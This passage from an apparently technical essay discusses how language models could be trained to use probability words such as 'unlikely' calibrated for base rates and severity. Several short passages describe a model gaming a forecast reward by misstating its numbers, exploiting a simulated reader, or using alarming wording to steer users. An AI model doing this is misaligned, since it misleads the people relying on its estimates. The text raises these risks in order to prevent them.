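Compensating is harder to judge. It seems to follow from the rule about impressions, because it aims to give the reader the right one. But if a model with a 20% estimate says "very unlikely", anyone who takes the phrase at face value will think the model is more confident that the complication won't happen than it really is. Whether this breaks the rule on calibration depends on whether "conveying" refers to a word's usual meaning or to the belief it produces, and the rule can be read either way. A model can comply on both readings by giving the number.

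OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the Spec as a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, now organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Calling a 20% probability "a real chance" to make people careful is hard to reconcile with that. Holding a word's meaning fixed and compensating could both count as truthful, so the definition doesn't settle which a model should do.

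Another passage in the new Model Spec, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns that a model undermines people's agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. This is a further reason not to exaggerate, because a model that picks a more alarming word to get someone to take a precaution has made part of the decision for them. The passage also encourages models to help people consider consequences they may have overlooked, and a model can do this by describing how bad the outcome would be in a separate sentence.

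Both companies' approaches let a model leave out probabilities when people don't want them. Anthropic says that someone with a difficult diagnosis may want to talk about it without hearing how likely a treatment is to work, and that Claude may need to find out gently what they want to know. But the constitution rules out deliberately vague answers meant to placate people. A patient who asks about the risk of something severe should therefore get the number, which the chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested often left out. If the model isn't sure whether the patient wants the number, it should ask.

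## How each policy could be trained and tested

The easiest way to make a model follow a policy is to ask for it in the prompt, but this is unreliable. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that prompts asking models to express uncertainty improved a faithfulness score by up to 0.2. On this scale, 1 means the strength of a model's wording matches its confidence perfectly, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The best prompt wording differed from model to model, and even with the best prompts, models still used wording that was too decisive when their confidence was low.

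Training works better. Several groups have trained models to use probability words, but mostly on quiz questions, where no answer is more serious than another. Unless an experiment is named below, the adaptations of their methods to base rates and severity are proposals.

### Mirroring: fitting the spread of people's answers

To make a model mirror readers, a developer needs to know what number people take each word to mean at each base rate and level of severity. The baseline experiment by Belem and colleagues is a good template. In it, 94 people each gave 28 answers, in steps of five percentage points, or 188 answers for each of 14 words. Repeating this for each combination of two base rates and two levels of severity would take about 10,500 answers.

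The training objective is cross-entropy. If P(k) is the share of people who answer k in a given combination, and Q(k) is the model's probability of answering k, it is

H = −Σ P(k) × log Q(k)

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's distribution of answers, Q, equals the readers' distribution, P, so the model learns the whole spread of answers. Suppose half of readers take a word to mean 20% and half take it to mean 60%. A model that gives each answer half the time scores 0.69, while one that says 20% nine times out of ten and 60% otherwise scores 1.20. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy if each person's answer is a separate training example. If a developer averaged the answers first, the model would learn to say 40%, an answer no reader gave.

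Rewarding a model for agreeing with people would also teach it to give the most popular answer every time, instead of reproducing the spread of people's answers. Belem and colleagues score each answer by the share of people who gave it. If four in ten people say 20%, three say 10% and three say 30%, a model that always says 20% scores 0.40, while a model that reproduces the full spread scores 0.34 on average. The score is still fine for comparing models.

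Cleaning the data can do similar damage. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 50,000 ratings of how confident 10,000 sentences sounded. To remove careless answers, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of reliable workers' ratings for each level of confidence, then dropped every rating more than one standard deviation from the mean. This left 12,762 ratings, about a quarter. If everyone had answered like the reliable workers, about two-thirds would have remained, so either many people were careless or the filter removed many honest readings.

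The filter suited Tao and colleagues' purpose, which was to build a fast program that turns a sentence into one number. The program's typical error was about 7 points, compared with 13.5 for GPT-5, though they filtered the test ratings in the same way. For mirroring, it would be better to exclude people who fail unrelated attention checks and keep everyone else's unusual answers.

Fitting a smooth curve to people's readings of a phrase can also lose information. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the readings of each phrase with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 set by two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β means that readers agree more. Petridis and colleagues say that people's readings of "possible" divide into one group near zero and another near 50%. No Beta curve has humps in both places, but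 separate bins can represent both groups.

The developer also has to decide whose readings to collect. Laypeople assign higher probabilities to surgeons' phrases than surgeons do, so a model trained on a mixture of their readings would predict neither group well. Each training example should say which group the reading came from, so that a user can ask how patients or surgeons would read a phrase.

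Readers' answers also don't show which words speakers choose. To train a model to choose words as speakers do, the developer has to give people a probability and a scenario, record the phrases they write, and fit the model to those phrases with the same objective.

The most likely failure is that the model learns shortcuts. If most severe events in the data are also rare, it can't learn the effects of severity and rarity separately, and if there are only a few scenarios, it may memorise that "stroke" goes with lower numbers. The developer should check the fit on events that were not in the training data.

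### Holding fixed: a number first, then a table

The simplest way to hold meanings fixed is to have the model produce a number and then look up the word. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) used a similar method to train Google's Gemini 1.0 models in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*. Each model answered quiz questions and then judged whether its answers were true, and the probability it gave to "true" served as its confidence. The researchers corrected these numbers using questions with known answers, then used a survey-based table to convert each number to a phrase, such as "unlikely" for 18–39%. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on its own answers with the phrases added.

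The resulting phrases were well calibrated on new questions from the same collections. Calibration was best when the phrase came after the answer, perhaps because the phrase couldn't influence an answer the model had already given.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, measured a model's confidence by sampling ten answers to each question and checking how often the other samples were compatible with a given answer. A model that names the same film director nearly every time counts as confident, even if it is wrong. They chose a word to match that confidence from a table based on Vogel and colleagues' averages, worked it into the answer and fine-tuned the model on the result. For OLMo 2 13B, an open model, fine-tuning raised faithfulness from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking for uncertainty in the prompt achieved only 0.58. Accuracy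 fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and on how they added the words.

Eikema and colleagues then replaced every word in the table (55–70%, for example, became "reasonably possible"), and the score was 0.80. So a model can probably learn any sensible table. But this doesn't show that people would understand the new words as intended, because the researchers also gave the new table to the model that graded the answers.

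Both tables ignore context, so in effect both methods teach fixed meanings. Neither experiment tested whether the meanings stay fixed when the subject is a tumour instead of a film director. They could drift if the model has learned to write the words directly, but not if ordinary software looks up the word after the model has given its number.

Some evidence supports separating the two steps. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave models the central value of a set of predictions, instead of making them work it out from 100 samples, the setting had less influence on the models' choice of words. The words still fitted the numbers poorly, which a look-up would fix.

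A look-up can't correct a wrong estimate, though. If a model raises its estimate because the outcome is frightening, the look-up will return too strong a word.

### Holding fixed: pairs that differ only in consequence

To remove the influence of severity on the number, a developer can train on pairs of prompts that describe the same event with different consequences. For example, both prompts could say that an engineer called a power cut on your street tonight "unlikely", but your freezer contains ice lollies in one and medicine that a relative needs to stay alive in the other. The contents of the freezer don't affect the chance of a power cut, just as the cliffs in Harris and Corner's experiment didn't affect the sea level.

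Training then minimises

error on the task + λ × difference within the pair

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For reading, the difference can be the squared gap between the model's two numbers. For writing, it can be half the sum, over all words, of the absolute difference between the word's probabilities in the two prompts. If the model writes "unlikely" 80% of the time and "a real chance" 20% of the time for the lollies, but 50% each for the medicine, the difference is 0.3.

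The first term is needed because without it the model could avoid the penalty by answering "50%" or "possible" every time. The task could be to recover a speaker's recorded estimate when reading, and to choose the table's word for a stated probability when writing. None of the experiments described here used such a penalty.

The event must stay constant because different events have different base rates. In the earlier Bayesian example, the best reading of "likely" was 73% for a common event and 51% for a rare one. If a developer paired "a cold is likely" with "a stroke is likely", the penalty would pull both readings towards 62%, where each would be wrong by 11 points, even though severity didn't cause the gap. If the developer applied the same penalty to the model's own estimates, it would push the model towards rating strokes as likely as colds.

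Some pairs meant to vary only the severity of an event also change its probability. People take more care when more is at stake, so a fire isn't equally probable in a warehouse full of explosives and one full of paper. Before training, a separate group of people should judge whether the event is equally probable in both versions. The reading set should also leave out doctors breaking bad news to patients, because severity may be real evidence that the doctor is softening the wording out of tact.

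The model may also learn to express the difference elsewhere. It could write "unlikely" in both answers but add "this really could happen" when the medicine is at stake. It's better to apply the penalty only to the probability than to penalize the whole answer more strongly, since the model should mention that the medicine will spoil. People should also read the full answers and say what chance the model seems to have in mind.

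### Compensating: rewarding the reader's forecast

A developer can train a model to compensate by rewarding it for the accuracy of its reader's beliefs. The model writes an answer, a simulated reader (usually another model) turns it into a forecast, and the reward depends on how well the forecast matches what happened. The developer doesn't need to specify how readers shift the meanings of words, because the model can learn by trial and error which words lead to good forecasts.

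Squared error is a suitable measure. Let p be the true probability and b the reader's belief. The error is (1 − b)² if the event happens and b² if it doesn't, so on average it is

p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b² = (b − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the reader, so the error is lowest when b = p. In the earlier example of a grave complication with a 20% chance, readers take "a real chance" to mean 40%, "unlikely" to mean 30% and "very unlikely" to mean 20%. The expected errors are 0.20, 0.17 and 0.16, so training should lead the model to write "very unlikely". But the last two errors differ by only 0.01 and individual outcomes are noisy, so it would take about 250 cases for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

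The idea comes from *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), in which Band, Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to write paragraphs that help people forecast the answers to related questions. First they sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model merge them into a summary, which stated each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared in the paragraphs. Llama learned to imitate these summaries.

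The second step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more common. A simulated reader listed the possible answers it found in each paragraph and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. Band and colleagues also penalised the model for moving too far from its earlier writing, which made it harder for the model to exploit quirks of the simulated reader.

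Both human and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs than from paragraphs written by a version trained only to be factually correct, and their forecasts were about as accurate or more accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement also held for science questions and short biographies.

This is good evidence that the method works for confidence in general, but Band and colleagues told readers to ignore their background knowledge, which is the source of the base-rate effect, and quiz questions have no grave outcomes. To teach a model to compensate, a developer would need readers who use what they know and scenarios with something at stake.

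Like squared error, the logarithmic reward is best on average when b = p, but it penalizes very low probabilities much more heavily when the event happens. If the reader gave the event a 1% chance, the squared error is 0.980, and at 0.1% it is 0.998, which is hardly worse. The logarithmic reward falls from −4.6 to −6.9 for the same change.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five rewards of this kind by training a model to give numerical forecasts of news events. Training reduced the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies from 11.0 percentage points to 4.3 with the logarithmic reward and 5.7 with squared error. Training with squared error gave slightly better results when forecasts were scored by squared error. The main comparison used one training run per reward, so small differences may be chance. For rare,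 grave outcomes, the logarithmic reward still seems the better choice, because the difference between 1% and 0.1% can decide whether a precaution is worthwhile.

Either reward could teach the model to misstate its estimates, because Clelland and Haigh found that severity can raise people's estimates even when they read an exact figure. If readers who see "20%" end up believing 25% when the outcome is grave, the model gets a higher reward by writing "15%", even when its own estimate is 20%. To prevent this, the developer should require any number in the answer to match the estimate the model gave before choosing its wording, and let the training change only the words.

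### When the simulated reader is wrong

A model that compensates for a simulated reader will mislead people if they read words differently from the simulation. Suppose severity makes people add h points to a word's meaning and the simulated reader adds s points. The model learns to choose words that are s points lower, so people end up believing

b = p + h − s

If people add 10 points for severity but the simulated reader adds 20, people will read a 20% risk as 10%. If the simulated reader ignores severity, the model won't compensate for it.

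Belem and colleagues found that models tend to assign a lower probability to an uncertainty word when they rate the statement it describes as false. If a simulated reader made this error, a model trained with it would learn to use stronger words for such statements.

The best simulated reader would therefore be a model trained to mirror people, so the mirroring data is useful even to a developer who doesn't want the final model to mirror anyone. The developer should keep some human readers out of the training data and use them to check the results.

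A model could compensate by using a look-up table instead of reinforcement learning. Yeh and colleagues built a table of phrases with the distribution of readings for each, and had a model rewrite answers using the phrases whose distributions best matched the intended confidence. Their table has one row per phrase, so each phrase has the same meaning in every context. A table with a row for each phrase at each base rate and level of severity would let the model compensate for both.

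In their experiments, this reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions from the same dataset. But the researchers used the same three small language models in place of the audience, both to build the table and to grade the answers. They checked these models against Tao and colleagues' human ratings, but the improvement could still be partly specific to those models.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains models based on whether an answer is right and whether a simulated listener would accept it. The trained models sounded more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and declined to answer more often. This training helps stop people from believing false answers, but it isn't precise enough for compensation. A sensible listener would reject both a claim with a 20% chance of being true and one with a 30% chance, so the model would learn little about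 how to distinguish them.

### What preference training may reward instead

Most chatbots also go through preference training, in which people (or a model that imitates them) compare answers and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. The people comparing answers usually can't tell whether a risk is really 20%. They may prefer alarm because it seems responsible, comfort because it is kind, or "it depends on many factors" because it can't be wrong. Each of these preferences could grow stronger as the possible outcome gets more severe.

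The evidence for this is only indirect. Chaudhry and colleagues found that Gemini models were better calibrated before this kind of later training than after it, but they measured the models' confidence in quiz answers, not their words for risks. The chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested left out numbers more often for severe conditions, but nobody has shown that preference training was the cause.

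A developer could test this on the reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences. The developer would take an answer based on a known 20% estimate and change only the phrase, from "very unlikely" up to "a real chance", then use the reward model to score each version for both the ice lollies and the medicine. If the best-scoring phrase is stronger for the medicine, the reward model rewards alarming wording. If it is weaker, the reward model may reward comforting wording, though the weaker phrase could also correct for how readers interpret it when the outcome is severe.

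Chaudhry and colleagues suggest applying their method before preference training. Preference training could then undo some of the method's effect, so any test of the policy should use the finished model.

### A test that crosses base rate with severity

An experimenter can find out which policy a model follows by combining several probability words with two base rates and two consequences. The power cut scenario works well because the street can have either old overhead lines that fail in most storms or buried cables that almost never fail, and the freezer can contain either lollies or medicine. It's best to describe the base rate without a number, so that readers don't anchor on it, and to ask them at the end how common they think power cuts are on that street.

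In the reading half, the engineer says that a power cut is "likely", and the model or person states what probability the engineer has in mind. Suppose people show the average base-rate effect of 11 points and a severity effect of 8 points, and the two simply add up. With an invented starting value of 55%, the predictions are:

| Reading policy | Rare, mild | Rare, grave | Common, mild | Common, grave |
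|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 55% | 63% | 66% | 74% |
| Holding fixed | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Using the base rate but not severity | 55% | 55% | 66% | 66% |

The last row is the policy that suits a doctor's note to colleagues. Compensating has no row because it applies only to writing.

If an experiment compared only a rare, grave event with a common, mild one, such as a stroke with a cold, a mirroring model would show a gap of just 3 points. Researchers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model keeps the meanings of probability words fixed.

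In the writing half, the model has a final estimate of 20% in every cell and must describe it without a number. The phrases, from weakest to strongest, are "very unlikely", "unlikely", "a real chance" and "a good chance". Suppose readers add 10 points when the outcome is grave and subtract 10 when the event is rare. Human speakers choose a phrase one step stronger for a grave outcome and another step stronger for a rare event, though the evidence on rare events is mixed.

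| Writing policy | Rare, mild | Rare, grave | Common, mild | Common, grave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | A real chance | A good chance | Unlikely | A real chance |
| Holding fixed | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Compensating | A real chance | Unlikely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

Only the common, grave event distinguishes all three policies. For the rare, grave event, the effects of base rate and severity on readers' interpretations cancel out, so a model that compensates for them looks like one that holds its meanings fixed. For the rare, mild event, the compensating model looks like one that mirrors speakers.

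Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' experiment is close to the writing half, but it changed the event along with the stakes. A better test would change only the stakes. It would also let the model write freely, as it does when people use chatbots, instead of choosing from a list.

The experimenter needs human answers to the same scenarios the model is given, with each person seeing only one version of each scenario. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 30 points, as in Bonnefon and Villejoubert's experiment, an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect requires about 220 people per level of severity. Asking a model the same question hundreds of times does not replace testing it on many different scenarios. The experimenter should also report the size of each shift in points, not just whether it is statistically significant.

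Petridis and colleagues' round trip, in which a model turns a number into a word and back, could serve as another check if the two steps used different contexts. The model would choose a phrase for a 20% chance when the medicine is at stake, then read the same phrase when only the lollies are. When power cuts are common and the model uses the phrases above, a model that holds its meanings fixed would return to 20%, one that mirrors speakers when it writes would get 30%, and one that compensates would get 10%. This assumes that the model reads the phrase in the mild context as people do.

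The final test of a compensating model is whether real readers reach the right belief. The experimenter should ask readers how likely they think the event is, not what they think the writer meant.

### One model with several policies

The same model may need to estimate what a doctor meant, give its own view and predict how patients would interpret the doctor's words, so the training data should include all three tasks. For a note that says "slight chance of stroke", one example could ask what probability the doctor had in mind (about 5%), another could ask for the model's own estimate given a later scan (15%), and a third could ask how 100 patients would interpret the note (a spread of answers). Because the note is the same each time, the model can only get all three right if its answer depends on the question.

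Another option is to separate the estimate from the wording. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, first used reinforcement learning to make a model's stated confidence match how consistently it answered. A second model then rewrote each answer, choosing from phrases that suited the number and taking the audience and style into account. On ten sets of questions, average faithfulness for Qwen3-8B, an open model, rose from 0.54 to 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Eikema and colleagues' method. (The scoring differs slightly from theirs, so these numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

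A developer can then change the wording without repeating the expensive first stage. The rewriting model gets a single table if the policy is to hold meanings fixed, or the table for the relevant base rate and severity if the policy is to compensate. Eikema and colleagues suggest that numerical estimates could also let the wording match how an individual user interprets each word, though they leave this to future work.

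The rewriting step could also bring the severity effect back. A model given both the number and the frightening consequence may pick the strongest allowed phrase. To hold meanings fixed, the software should choose the phrase before the rewriting model receives the context, and check afterwards that the phrase is still there.

Training a model on several policies could also make them interfere with each other. A model that has practised predicting how anxious patients interpret probability words might start to read doctors' notes the same way. The developer should run the crossed test separately for each kind of question, and also for vague ones like "What does 'slight chance' mean here?", where the model has to infer whose meaning the user wants.
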